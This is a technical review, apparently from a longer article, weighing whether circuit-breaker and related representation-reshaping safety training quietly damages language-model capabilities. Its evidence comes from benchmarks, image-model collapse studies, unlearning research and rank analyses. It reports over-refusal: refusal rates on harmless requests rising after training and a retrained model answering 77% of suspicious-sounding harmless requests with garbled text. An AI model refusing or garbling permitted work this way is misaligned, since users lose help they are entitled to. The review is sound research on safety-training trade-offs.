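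The same training cut the average success rate of attacks from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3. An adversarially trained Mistral model scored only 6.00 on MT-Bench, and 31.7% of attacks on it still succeeded. Zou and colleagues concluded that circuit breakers impose "almost no penalty on standard capability". They also built Cygnet, a version of Llama-3 that scored higher than the original on both MT-Bench (8.21) and the six-test average (71.9). Cygnet combines circuit breakers with other methods of controlling hidden states, so its gains can't be credited to circuit breakers alone.

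The claim of a drop below 1% holds for MT-Bench and the averages, but not for every test. HellaSwag scores fell by 2.2 points on Mistral and 1.8 on Llama-3. With about 10,000 questions, a HellaSwag score near 80% has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so these drops are probably real. The gains that offset them in the averages are less certain. GSM8K has only 1,319 questions, and Mistral's gain of 1.2 points is within sampling error.

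Later tests of the released Llama-3 model mostly agree. Simko and colleagues found changes of −0.15 on MMLU, +0.08 on GSM8K and −0.29 on HellaSwag, although their HellaSwag set-up differed (the original model scored 57.8). The MT-Bench result is more doubtful. Wertheizer and colleagues found that the released model scored 0.76 points higher than the original because 75% of its answers ran on into further turns of the conversation, which the grading model scored as thoroughness. When they retrained the model from the published recipe, the extra turns stopped and it scored 0.18 below the original. The 8.00 in the table may be inflated in the same way.

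Zou and colleagues also counted refusals on 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. After training, the refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral and nearly tripled on Llama-3, from 2.2% (11 requests) to 6.2% (31 requests). They pointed out that Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model of the time, refused 20.6%. That is a fair defence of the method's usability, but measuring its side effects requires comparing each model with itself before training.

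Yousefpour and colleagues also report that RepBend preserves capability, including in models with 2 and 14 billion parameters. The claim looks weaker for RepBend, however, because Simko and colleagues found that the GSM8K score of the released RepBend version of Llama-3 had dropped from 75% to 49%.

### The retain loss penalises drift directly

The most direct reason to expect little harm to capabilities is that the retain loss measures the side effect itself. Circuit-breaker training leaves Llama-3's weights after layer 20 unchanged, so the model's output is a fixed function of its hidden states at that layer. If training doesn't change those states for a given text, it doesn't change any next-token probability for that text either.

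Loss terms that constrain a model's output can matter a lot for capability. When Wertheizer and colleagues removed both terms in one run on Mistral, the model did very well on tests of over-refusal, but its MMLU score fell from 62.5% to 41.2%. With the terms in place and other settings adjusted, the score fell by 1.5 points.

However, the guarantee holds only where the loss reaches zero. A circuit-breaker run of 150 steps with a batch size of 16 uses at most 2,400 retain examples, so the model's behaviour on all other inputs depends on generalisation from those examples.

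Zou and colleagues' other experiments suggest that the generalisation is good within a domain. For a model that calls software functions, they added harmless function calls to the retain set, and the score on a function-calling benchmark rose from 74.8 to 76.0. For a model that reads images, they added harmless image conversations, and scores on two benchmarks changed by −0.5 and +0.1 points. By contrast, simply instructing these models to avoid harm lowered the function-calling score by 2.8 points and one of the image scores by 3.3. But in both cases they tested the kind of task that they had added to the retain set. Adding such tasks is good practice for a developer, but the results are only weak evidence about kinds of task that were left out.

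The worst result so far is on harmless requests that sound suspicious. The version of Llama-3 that Wertheizer and colleagues retrained lost only 1.6 points on MMLU, but it answered 77% of such requests in the OR-Bench benchmark with garbled text.

### High-dimensional space has room

A second argument is that a model's representation space seems to have plenty of room to put harmful states without disturbing anything. Two random directions in a space of d dimensions have a cosine that averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√d. For d = 4,096, the width of Llama-3-8B, that is 1/64, or an angle of about 89 degrees. The chance that a random pair has a cosine above 0.1 in size is at most 2·exp(−4,096 × 0.1² / 2), or about 3 in a billion. Even a set of 10,000 random directions, more than twice the number of dimensions, would most likely contain no such pair.

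This is true of any two directions, but a direction can be almost perpendicular to each harmless direction without being almost perpendicular to the space they span together. If harmless text uses k dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of √(k/d) with that space, which is 0.16 for k = 100 and 0.5 for k = 1,024. So the amount of room depends on how many dimensions harmless text needs. That number may be large, given that Pythia-1B could answer science questions without its ten longest directions but not with those ten alone.

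Hidden states are also far from random, because they share a large common offset. If their deviations from the centre are unrelated, the 0.3 ratio of spread to offset in GPT-2's last layer gives two hidden states a cosine of 1/(1 + 0.3²), or 0.92, which puts them 23 degrees apart. This helps the argument in one respect. A harmful state that training turns by 90 degrees ends up at least 67 degrees from a typical harmless one, so it can't land among the harmless states by accident, provided the layer really has an offset of this size.

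The larger difficulty is that training doesn't move hidden states. It changes weights, and the same weights process every text. Consider the simplest low-rank adapter, ΔW = u·vᵀ, which adds (v·x)·u to a layer's output for an input x. To move a harmful input x_h by exactly u, one can set v = x_h/‖x_h‖². A harmless input x_s of the same length then moves by

cos(x_h, x_s)·u

How far the harmless input moves relative to the harmful one depends on how similar the two are when they enter the layer. With a cosine of 0.92 it moves 92% as far, whereas it would move 1/64 as far if the inputs were random. The amount of empty space at the destination doesn't appear in the formula.

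Training can do better than this by finding a v that responds only to what distinguishes harmful inputs, and the retain loss pushes training toward such a v. This should work well for a recipe or a poem, but less well for near-boundary requests, which share many features with harmful ones. Real networks have non-linear steps that can sharpen the distinction, so the calculation is only a rough guide to where spillover will occur.

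Measurements by Wertheizer and colleagues are consistent with this. On Mistral, they compared runs with and without the term that pushes hidden states away from the second model's. The term lowered the CKA similarity between the two models from 0.58 to 0.28 on harmful prompts and left it at about 0.96 on harmless Wikipedia text. On near-boundary prompts, which they had exempted from the term, similarity fell from 0.75 to 0.66. They attribute this kind of drift to the adapter using the same weights for all prompts.

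There is also some evidence that safety and general ability share directions. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that removing the direction associated with refusal from four reasoning models lowered scores on mathematics, science and general reasoning in ten of twelve comparisons, typically by 5 to 30% of their original value. Removing a direction from all text is much cruder than moving only harmful states, and a refusal direction isn't the same thing as a harmful state. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety-related features are separate from the model's other features.

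### Fine-tuning reuses existing computations

The third argument comes from research on what fine-tuning does inside a model. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) studied entity tracking, which means keeping track of which things in a text have which properties. Models fine-tuned on mathematics are much better at it. The study found that mostly the same circuit, or set of internal components, does the tracking before and after fine-tuning, and that the improvement came mainly from better handling of information about position. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) found that in small, controlled settings, fine-tuning often added a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remained underneath. If safety training works like this too, it should leave most of the model's internal mechanisms intact.

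*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025), however, notes that earlier studies often used tasks on which the model already did well, such as one with 98% accuracy before fine-tuning. On tasks where fine-tuning meaningfully improves performance, it finds that new circuits emerge, mainly through changes in the connections between components. How much a model reuses its existing circuits therefore seems to depend on how much the training requires it to change.

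All three studies looked at ordinary fine-tuning, where a model that can already do most of a task can easily lower the loss by reusing its existing computation with a small adjustment. But a circuit-breaker loss stays high as long as the hidden states for harmful text resemble those from before training, so the model can't lower it by keeping that computation unchanged.

Reuse might still occur in another form. If circuit breaking works by adding a long vector to the original harmful state, that vector would be a wrapper in the sense above, and it would reduce capability only slightly. But the harmful computation would remain underneath, which is the weakness of refusal training that circuit breakers were meant to fix. So the more strongly the reuse argument supports expecting little capability loss, the less it supports thinking that the protection is deep.

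### Use in deployed models

A company that had trained a large commercial model this way would have much better evidence about the effect on capability, but it is not publicly known whether any company has deployed such a model. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has at least considered the method. Its *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) listed circuit breakers among the safeguards that the company "may potentially utilize", and cited Zou and colleagues.

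xAI's later documents describe other methods. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes input filters and training on demonstrations of appropriate answers. According to the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), xAI fine-tuned that model on examples that reason about its refusal policy, then used reinforcement learning on harmless and harmful requests. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since June, lists safety training, system prompts and filters, and no longer mentions circuit breakers. These documents don't prove that xAI never used circuit breakers, since companies don't disclose every detail of training.

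Companies read hidden states in production. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) describes a system in which a probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a second check that uses more compute. The system refuses 0.05% of production traffic, down from 0.38%. A probe doesn't change the model's weights, so the only harm it does to users is through false alarms. But it may protect less well than circuit breakers. Zou and colleagues compared the two on Llama-3 at the same refusal rate on harmless requests. Attacks succeeded 9.0% of the time against a linear probe and 3.1% against circuit breakers, even though the attackers weren't trying to fool the probe.

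The evidence that the capability loss is small comes from open models of 2 to 14 billion parameters, mostly Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Larger models are wider, so their representations have more geometric room, but they also have more abilities for a retain set to cover.

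## The case that the cost is real but unseen

The worry about unseen harm comes largely from research on image models. Training those models with a loss that reorganises their hidden states can make the states less useful for new tasks while the score on the original task holds steady or rises. If safety training did the same to a language model, standard benchmarks could miss it.

### Dimensional collapse

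Contrastive learning can leave a network using only part of its output space, even though it pushes dissimilar examples apart. In *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) trained SimCLR on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and computed the covariance matrix of the network's 128-dimensional output vectors for held-out photographs. Some of the eigenvalues were almost zero, which means the vectors barely varied in those directions.

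They give two mechanisms, and prove both for linear networks. One is strong augmentation, which means altering the pictures heavily when making the similar pairs. In a network with a single layer, z = Wx, training changes the weights at the rate

dW/dt = W(Σ₀ − Σ₁)

where Σ₀ measures how much different pictures vary in each direction and Σ₁ measures how much the alterations vary. Wherever Σ₁ is larger, the weights decay exponentially. Suppose pictures vary by 1 in each of two directions, while the alterations vary by 0.5 in one and by 2 in the other. If both matrices stay fixed, then by time 5 the weights have grown 12-fold in the first direction and shrunk to 0.7% of their starting size in the second. The network discards whatever varies more within pairs than between them.

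The other mechanism is implicit regularisation, the tendency of gradient descent to find simple solutions that the loss doesn't require. It appears even with weak augmentation, once the network has two layers, z = W₂W₁x. The two weight matrices line up, and if they start out equally strong, each singular value σ grows at a rate proportional to σ³. If two otherwise identical directions start at 0.2 and 0.1, the second has reached only 0.115 when the first reaches 1. The signal passes through both layers, so the first direction is then 76 times as strong as the second, up from 4 times at the start.

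The first mechanism has a fairly close counterpart in safety training. A loss that pulls all harmful states together treats harmful texts as altered copies of one another, so it penalises every feature that distinguishes them. The second mechanism applies less well. A low-rank adapter is also a product of two matrices, and gradient descent may favour a few strong directions in it, but this would narrow only the correction the adapter adds to the hidden states, not the hidden states themselves.

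### Class collapse

Supervised contrastive learning uses labels to decide which examples to pull together. Graf, Hofer and colleagues (2021) proved in *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning* that its loss is lowest only when all examples of a class sit at a single point and the class points are equally far apart, so three classes form an equilateral triangle. The proof assumes equal numbers of examples per class and a network flexible enough to put any example anywhere. With only the labels "harmful" and "harmless", the optimum would be two opposite points on a line, which has an effective rank of 1 however wide the model is.

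Ordinary classifiers move towards a similar arrangement without a contrastive loss. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) kept training image classifiers that had stopped making errors on the training set. Across seven datasets and three types of network, variation within each class shrank towards zero at the last layer. They named this neural collapse and thought it beneficial, because accuracy on new images and resistance to adversarial attacks improved over the same period.

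Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) are more sceptical in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*. They found that the collapse happens on training images but not on new ones, and they point out that a complete collapse would discard useful information. Suppose a network learns to sort ten kinds of picture into animals and objects, five kinds each, and maps each group to a single point. A classifier using its features could then tell the ten kinds apart with at most 20% accuracy, because the features would show only which group a picture belongs to, and it would have to guess among the five kinds in that group.

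They also ran a milder version of this experiment with eight kinds of picture. They trained a network on the two broad labels, saved copies at several stages, and fine-tuned each copy to recognise all eight kinds. The more collapsed copies ended up less accurate. But collapse tends to increase with training, so training length may explain part of the result.

### Better separation, worse transfer

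More direct evidence comes from Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* They trained the same image network on ImageNet with nine different losses, eight times each. To measure how tightly each class clustered, they used

R² = 1 − (average cosine distance within classes) / (average cosine distance overall)

which is 0 if the classes don't cluster at all and 1 if each has collapsed to a single direction. They then froze the network and trained a linear classifier on its last hidden layer to recognise things it had not been trained on, such as models of car. The table gives five of the nine losses, with accuracies in percent.

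| Loss | ImageNet | Class separation (R²) | Cars, network frozen | Cars, whole network fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (the standard loss) | 77.0 | 0.349 | 60.3 | 91.3 |
| Sigmoid | 77.9 | 0.427 | 56.1 | 91.8 |
| Logit penalty | 77.7 | 0.601 | 48.3 | 91.2 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.641 | 36.7 | 91.3 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.845 | 15.3 | 91.4 |

Networks trained with each alternative loss function matched or beat the standard loss on ImageNet, but all of them were less accurate at classifying cars when their weights were frozen. Across all nine losses and eight new datasets, greater class separation went with worse transfer, with a rank correlation of −0.93.

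Another of their experiments varied the temperature, a setting in the cosine softmax loss. Raising it from 0.04 to 0.08 increased class separation from 0.56 to 0.77. ImageNet accuracy stayed at about 77.6%, but accuracy on cars fell from 45.1% to 25.7%. Testing only on ImageNet would have missed this drop.

However, the differences almost disappeared when Kornblith and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on the new task (last column of the table), which is evidence against the pessimistic view. Using CKA, they found that the loss functions had changed only about the last third of the network, which fine-tuning rewrites anyway. The distinctions were still available in earlier layers. Class separation therefore harms a frozen network much more than a fine-tuned one, although the collapsed copies that Hui and colleagues fine-tuned did show some lasting damage.

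Slightly more separation gave slightly better transfer on one of the eight datasets. That dataset consists of cat and dog breeds, most of which are also ImageNet classes, and clustering preserves the distinctions it trains on while losing others.

### What clustering harmful states would discard

"Harmful" is a broad label. Requests about explosives differ in the compounds they involve, and requests about poisoning differ in the drug and the dose. A chemist storing reagents or a doctor treating an overdose needs the same distinctions. RMU and the triplet loss both pull the representations of harmful requests together, which pushes the model to lose these distinctions, whereas circuit breakers have no clustering term.

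There seems to be no published measurement of class collapse caused by safety training, so this step rests on argument. The theorem of Graf and colleagues also doesn't apply directly to the triplet loss, because a margin lets the loss reach zero before the class collapses. With plain Euclidean distance and the margin of 1,500 that Simko and colleagues used, a harmful state 2,000 units from its original position can be up to 500 units from the average of the other harmful states and still have zero loss, so harmful states can still differ considerably from one another.

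Even if training completely collapses the hidden states of harmful texts into one cluster, the model loses distinctions only among the texts that end up there. A chemist's harmless question about reagents is unaffected if its own hidden state stays where it was. Clustering damages harmless work only if training also moves the hidden states of harmless texts. We can expect this because the model processes all texts with the same weights.

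### How damage spreads through shared weights

Let x be a harmless text, x′ a harmful one, and h(x) the hidden state of x at the layer where the loss applies. Let J(x) be the Jacobian of h(x), a matrix that records how much each entry of the hidden state changes when each weight changes slightly. By the chain rule, the gradient of a loss L on the harmful text with respect to the weights θ is J(x′)ᵀ ∂L/∂h(x′). One gradient step with learning rate η therefore changes the weights by

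Δθ = −η J(x′)ᵀ ∂L/∂h(x′)

The harmless text wasn't involved in this step, but its hidden state depends on the same weights. To a first approximation it moves by J(x)Δθ, which gives

Δh(x) ≈ −η J(x) J(x′)ᵀ ∂L/∂h(x′)

The last factor is the push that the loss gives to the harmful state. The product J(x)J(x′)ᵀ, known as the neural tangent kernel, determines how much of that push reaches the harmless state. It is large when the two texts rely on the same weights in similar ways. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses a formula of this form to study over-refusal, but for output scores instead of hidden states.

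When all the weights of a single layer h = Wx are trained, the kernel is the dot product x·x′ times the identity matrix, which agrees with the earlier single-layer calculation. A real adapter is less selective at first. B starts at zero and A starts random, so the kernel depends on the dot product of Ax and Ax′. If A has 16 rows, two perpendicular inputs typically have a cosine of about 0.25 in magnitude after this projection, far above the 1/64 typical of random inputs before it. Training also adjusts A, so it can correct this overlap later.

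The retain loss works through the same formula. It has no effect at the first step, because no harmless state has moved yet and a squared distance has zero gradient at zero. Later, a retain example s counteracts the shift in x's state, but only in proportion to J(x)J(s)ᵀ. Damage should therefore be greatest for texts that share a lot of computation with harmful texts and little with anything in the retain set.

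A toy example shows how a retain loss of zero can miss such damage. Suppose a layer's input has three features, for chemistry, everyday conversation and harmful intent. The harmful text is (1, 0, 1), the only retain example is small talk at (0, 1, 0), and training has to move the harmful state by a fixed vector u. Gradient descent from zero finds the smallest weight change that does this, which is u·vᵀ with v = (0.5, 0, 0.5). Small talk doesn't move, so the retain loss is zero, but a friendly chemistry question at (1, 1, 0) moves by half of u. If we add that question to the retain set, the solution becomes v = (0, 0, 1), which responds only to harmful intent, so the chemistry question no longer moves.

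### Evidence from unlearning

In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) proved a similar result for linear models that unlearn some of their training examples. Fine-tuning on all the retained examples restores the right answers for them, but an error can remain on other inputs, and its size depends on how much those inputs overlap with the forgotten examples. When an image classifier was made to forget the handwritten digit 9, its accuracy fell most for the digits whose hidden states were closest to those of 9.

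The same pattern appears in language models. *PreUnlearn* (2026) found in every setting it tried that damage shrinks with distance from the forgotten material. *GONE* (2026) and *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) measured distance between hidden states and also found the most damage nearby. The size of the effect depends heavily on the method. In *PreUnlearn*, damage to the nearest knowledge reached a ratio of 12.85 under gradient ascent, which trains the model to get the forgotten text wrong, but stayed between 1.05 and 1.65 under two gentler methods. Most of these methods train the output text, so the results support the general mechanism more than any claim about representation reshaping.

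In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six small language models on Wikipedia with a technique that steers knowledge of biology into a few dedicated weights. They applied it for a different share of training in each model. The more they used it, the further apart the hidden states for biology and other topics became. They then made all six models unlearn biology. For the same amount of forgetting, RMU and a form of gradient ascent each did about a quarter as much damage to other topics in the models with the most separate states as in the model with the least separate states. A third method showed a weaker trend.

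This is good evidence that shared structure causes collateral damage, though the technique may have changed other things about the models too. It also gives some support to the optimists, because RMU's damage to the retained topics was tiny in absolute terms, about a hundredth of the third method's. Medicine, chemistry and earth science, which are close to biology and were absent from the retain set, were damaged more than the retained topics, but it was unclear whether separation protected them from RMU. The models have 254 million parameters, far fewer than the models in the safety experiments.

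### Representation shattering

Spillover might also break the arrangement of many facts at once. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Representation Shattering in Transformers* using knowledge editing, which changes a model's weights to alter a single fact. They invented 2,048 entities, arranged them in a different random order on each of three circles, and trained a two-layer transformer on statements such as which entity is two places clockwise from another. The model recalled 94 to 99% of the facts, and its hidden states formed visible rings.

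They then edited one fact on one circle. They gave the editing method, ROME, facts from a second circle to hold fixed, much as a retain loss would, and none from the third. When the false answer was one place away from the true one, recall on the protected circle fell by 1.9 points. At two places it fell by 66.7 points, and at four by 75.4. Recall on the third circle fell by about as much as on the protected one. Even edits that corrected a mistake lowered recall by about 22 points on average.

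To measure the distortion, they compared the table D of distances between all pairs of entities before and after the edit:

R = ‖D_after − D_before‖ / ‖D_before‖

For corrective edits, R explained about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy. For false edits, R averaged 1.8 at one place and 22 at two. If these are plain ratios, the entities must have moved farther apart rather than simply collapsed together, because R can't exceed 1 when distances only shrink. Effective rank may not reflect that change.

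A test on Llama-3-8B used the months of the year, whose hidden states also form a ring. The researchers inserted 36 false statements about which month comes eight, nine or ten months after another. The further the false answers were from the truth, the more the ring broke up and the lower the model scored on a general reasoning benchmark. No one seems to have independently replicated the finding yet. *ManiEdit* (2026) builds an editing method on it, and *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) cites it as a reason to study how stable the main directions of the hidden states are.

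The comparison with safety training is loose. A false fact contradicts other facts the model has learned, while moving the model's representation of a harmful text doesn't contradict anything about harmless ones. Contradiction can't fully explain the damage, since corrective edits caused it too. But ROME also changes the weights in one step, without the repeated corrections that a retain loss makes during training. The result is better read as proof that a narrow change can have wide effects than as an estimate of how often safety training has them.

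### The frozen reference and the missing projector

The main reply is that circuit-breaker training differs from contrastive pretraining. Contrastive pretraining starts from random weights, and Jing and colleagues ran it for 100 passes through ImageNet. Circuit-breaker training starts from a finished model, lasts 150 steps and penalises drift from that model throughout. Hui and colleagues also note that models trained for less than one pass through their data don't collapse even on the training set. A general collapse of a language model's hidden states therefore looks unlikely. This reply is weaker for texts unlike anything in the retain set, because the drift penalty constrains hidden states on those texts only indirectly.

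Defenders can also point out that in self-supervised vision, the layers people use mostly don't collapse. SimCLR applies its loss after a projector, a small extra network that researchers discard after training, and the collapse occurs largely in the projector's output. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) reports a similar gap for a supervised classifier, whose average error on new datasets was 84% using features from after the projector and 57% using features from before it.

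This half of the reply doesn't carry over well, because the safety losses have no projector and act directly on the residual stream, which all later layers take as input. SimCLR trained without a projector is a closer comparison, and Jing and colleagues found that its hidden states collapsed. A linear classifier trained on them reached 51.5% on ImageNet, compared with 66.5% when SimCLR was trained with a two-layer projector. The argument that the cost is small therefore has to depend on the retain loss.

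### Three predictions

If the theory is right, the damage should be local, and it should show up in three places that a general benchmark hardly touches.

Harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones should be affected most, because they share the most computation with them. The model should answer these requests less well or refuse them more often, even when its MMLU score doesn't change. Adding similar requests to the retain set should reduce the damage.

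The model should also lose plasticity, meaning that it learns less from a new task with a fixed amount of training. The image results differ on how large this effect should be. The networks that Kornblith and colleagues fine-tuned in full recovered almost completely, while those of Hui and colleagues did not. The loss of plasticity should be largest on tasks that depend on distinctions within harmful text, such as toxicology.

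Safety training should weaken some probes but not others. A probe trained beforehand may fail only because the hidden states have moved. A new probe for harmfulness should do well, perhaps better than the old one, because clustering separates harmful requests from harmless ones more sharply. The real loss should appear in new probes trained to tell one kind of harmful request from another.

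## The case that rank and anisotropy say little about capability

A change in the effective rank of a language model's representations isn't damage in itself, because rank can fall during training that makes a model better and rise during training that makes it worse in some respects. A researcher could compute effective rank on the same texts before and after safety training, which would take much less work than writing tests for abilities that no benchmark covers, but a fall wouldn't be enough to show that the training had damaged the model.

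### Rank during pretraining

Li and colleagues tracked the geometry of open models' hidden states through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. They used copies that the developers had saved during pretraining of OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Pythia models with up to 12 billion. They ran 15,000 passages of web text through each copy and computed the effective rank and the decay exponent α of the last-layer hidden states.

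While the training loss fell almost steadily, the rank went through three phases. It collapsed during a short warmup, when the models produced repetitive text regardless of the prompt. It then grew by a factor of two to three in what Li and colleagues call the entropy-seeking phase. In the final, compression-seeking phase, it fell again as variance concentrated in the directions that already had the most. Intermediate layers followed the same pattern.

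They then tested what the models learned in each phase. They measured memorisation by comparing the models with a lookup table, which finds the longest run of preceding words that also occurs in the training data and predicts whatever followed it there. The Pythia models' predictions matched the table's most closely towards the end of the expansion. Their accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose mainly during the compression that followed, while their accuracy on the science questions of SciQ rose in both phases. Across the saved copies of each model, the correlation between SciQ accuracy and effective rank was between −0.62 and −0.89, so copies with lower rank tended to do better.

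These results don't show that compression causes the improvement. Anything that changes steadily late in training will correlate with accuracy, and Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational. But the results do show that a fall in rank doesn't always mean a loss of ability.

A toy model offers a possible explanation for why rank falls. It has one linear map that produces features and another that turns them into a score for each class, and it is trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting tokens. The rank grows as the model learns to separate the common classes. When it begins to separate the rare ones, it has fewer feature dimensions than classes, so it reuses the directions it already has, especially the longest, and the rank falls. The rank kept growing when all classes were equally common or when there were almost as many dimensions as classes.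 Language models meet both conditions for a fall, because some tokens are far more common than others and the vocabulary is much larger than the width of the model.

### Rank during post-training

Li and colleagues studied the three stages of post-training that turned Llama-3.1-8B, a pretrained model, into the assistant Tülu 3.1. Effective rank rose during the first two stages, which were supervised fine-tuning on example answers and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers with one marked as preferred. It fell during the third, reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, which rewards the model for answers that a program checks as correct, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

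In a separate experiment, higher effective rank came with better performance only on data like that used for fine-tuning. Li and colleagues took copies of OLMo-2-1B from different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each on a dataset of conversations. The later copies, which had higher effective rank, did better on held-out conversations from the same dataset but no better, or slightly worse, on conversations from a different one. A judging model rated their answers above those of copies fine-tuned on the second dataset 9% of the time, down from 14% for earlier copies.

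Li and colleagues tested the model on competition mathematics using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, during which rank fell, the model scored higher than before at pass@16 but lower at pass@256.

Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 1% of its attempts. Its expected pass@16 is 15% and its pass@256 is 92%. If training raises its success rate on one problem to 10% and lowers the other to zero, pass@16 rises to 41% and pass@256 falls to 50%. Whether this trade of variety for reliability counts as damage depends on how many attempts the user can make, which rank does not measure.

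Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always raise rank. Liu and colleagues saw it fall over four successive stages. Whether rank rises or falls seems to depend on the data and the training recipe.

### DPO as a contrastive loss

The rise in rank under DPO bears on the argument from dimensional collapse, because DPO has the form of a contrastive loss. For an answer y, let

r(y) = β·ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

where π(y) is the probability that the model in training assigns to the answer, π₀(y) is the probability under the model from before DPO, and β is a constant. For a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, the loss is

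L = −ln σ(r(y₊) − r(y₋)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Multiplying the top and bottom of σ by e^r(y₊) gives

L = −ln[ e^r(y₊) / (e^r(y₊) + e^r(y₋)) ]

The loss is small when the preferred answer makes up most of the total. With scores of 1 and 0, the preferred answer's share is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. SimCLR's loss has the same form, except that the sum in the denominator includes many dissimilar examples instead of one. Li and colleagues add that contrastive training of image models also tends to raise rank over time, as the network learns more features that tell examples apart. A contrastive loss can therefore spread a model's representations across more dimensions or compress them into fewer.

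However, DPO is only loosely related to the safety losses. RMU and the triplet loss pull the hidden states of different harmful texts together, while DPO computes its scores from the probabilities of whole answers and has no term that does this. The DPO result is a reason not to expect collapse merely because a loss is contrastive, but it does not resolve the concern about clustering.

### Long directions and useful directions

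Rank and ability don't always change together, because rank measures how variance is spread over directions, and a task may not need the directions with a lot of variance. Pythia-1B's results on SciQ were an example, and Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they removed directions from five other models. The table shows results for four of the six models, and guessing would score 0.25.

| Model | All directions | Ten longest removed | Only ten longest kept | Only fifty longest kept |
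|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.849 | 0.225 | 0.318 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.896 | 0.893 | 0.202 | 0.327 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.953 | 0.943 | 0.199 | 0.326 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.155 | 0.308 |

The other directions can supply almost everything that the ten longest contribute. Earlier work on word vectors may explain why. Mu and Viswanath (2018), as summarised in *Kronecker Embeddings*, found that the longest few directions mostly encode how common a word is and hardly encode its meaning.

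A direction can be useful even if it has very little variance. Suppose hidden states have two entries. The first has a variance of 100 and is irrelevant to the task. The second is 0.1 for half the texts and −0.1 for the other half, and its sign gives the right answer. A classifier that reads the second entry never makes a mistake, even though the effective rank is 1.001, which looks like total collapse. Multiplying the second entry by 100 raises the effective rank to 2 but doesn't change the classifier's accuracy. A later layer can make up for this kind of rescaling by adjusting its weights, unless the numbers become too small for the computer's precision.

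Li and colleagues read the ablation as support for measures that cover the whole spectrum, such as effective rank, because accuracy depended on many short directions together. Training that erased those directions would lower both rank and accuracy, so the ablation is not a reason to ignore rank altogether. It is stronger evidence against the participation ratio, which mostly reflects the long directions that the model didn't need for SciQ.

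### Higher rank with weaker safety

Rank can also rise when a model becomes less safe. In *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) sorted the examples in Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset, by how much each was likely to weaken a model's refusals. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on the top 1,000 examples, which look as harmless as those at the bottom, raised the success rate of harmful requests from 3.5% to 39%. Fine-tuning on the bottom 1,000 reduced it to zero.

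They then ran harmful prompts through both fine-tuned models, derived a transformation matrix from the hidden states at each layer, and computed its effective rank. The model that had lost its refusals had the higher rank, and the gap widened in later layers. The same happened with Llama-3 and Qwen2.5.

This evidence is suggestive but has two weaknesses. It compares two fine-tuned models, so it doesn't show that the rank rose above the original model's. The two training sets also differed in style. For Llama-3.1, answers averaged 349 tokens in the top examples and 48 in the bottom ones, and training on longer answers might change the geometry for reasons unrelated to safety.

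The direction of the difference is still plausible, because a model that refuses every harmful request can represent them all in much the same way, whereas a model that complies has to prepare a different answer to each. A low rank on harmful prompts may therefore be a sign that safety training has worked, and the triplet loss is designed to produce that low rank.

### The debate over isotropy

The evidence that reducing anisotropy improves a language model's capabilities is mixed. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found that word representations in GPT-2's last layer have an average cosine similarity close to 1. This looked like a defect because subtracting the mean from older, fixed word vectors had improved results on several tasks. *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023) cites methods that reduced anisotropy in language models and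 raised their scores, and argues for training objectives that avoid it from the start. But according to the summary in *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (2024), greater isotropy helped with comparing sentences and with multilingual tests, but didn't consistently help with general language understanding.

Part of the disagreement comes from the measure, average cosine similarity. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split it into the contributions of individual entries of the hidden state for GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, whose hidden states all have 768 entries. A single entry supplied more than 99% of the total in two late layers of XLNet, and 76% in the last layer of GPT-2.

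Setting vector entries to zero one at a time showed that the entries that dominated cosine similarity were not the ones that most affected the model's predictions, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT. So a model can look almost completely anisotropic because of an entry that has little influence on its predictions.

Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, changed isotropy directly. They measured it from the covariance eigenvalues, which a shift in the mean doesn't affect, and added a term to the fine-tuning loss to raise or lower it. They trained three small models (BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT) on nine tasks, with five runs for each setting. Lowering isotropy improved the average score in 21 of 27 comparisons, and raising it tended to lower performance. They also tested an older penalty on cosine similarity and found that it moved the mean towards zero but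 left isotropy as low as before. Some earlier gains that researchers credited to isotropy may therefore have come from centring.

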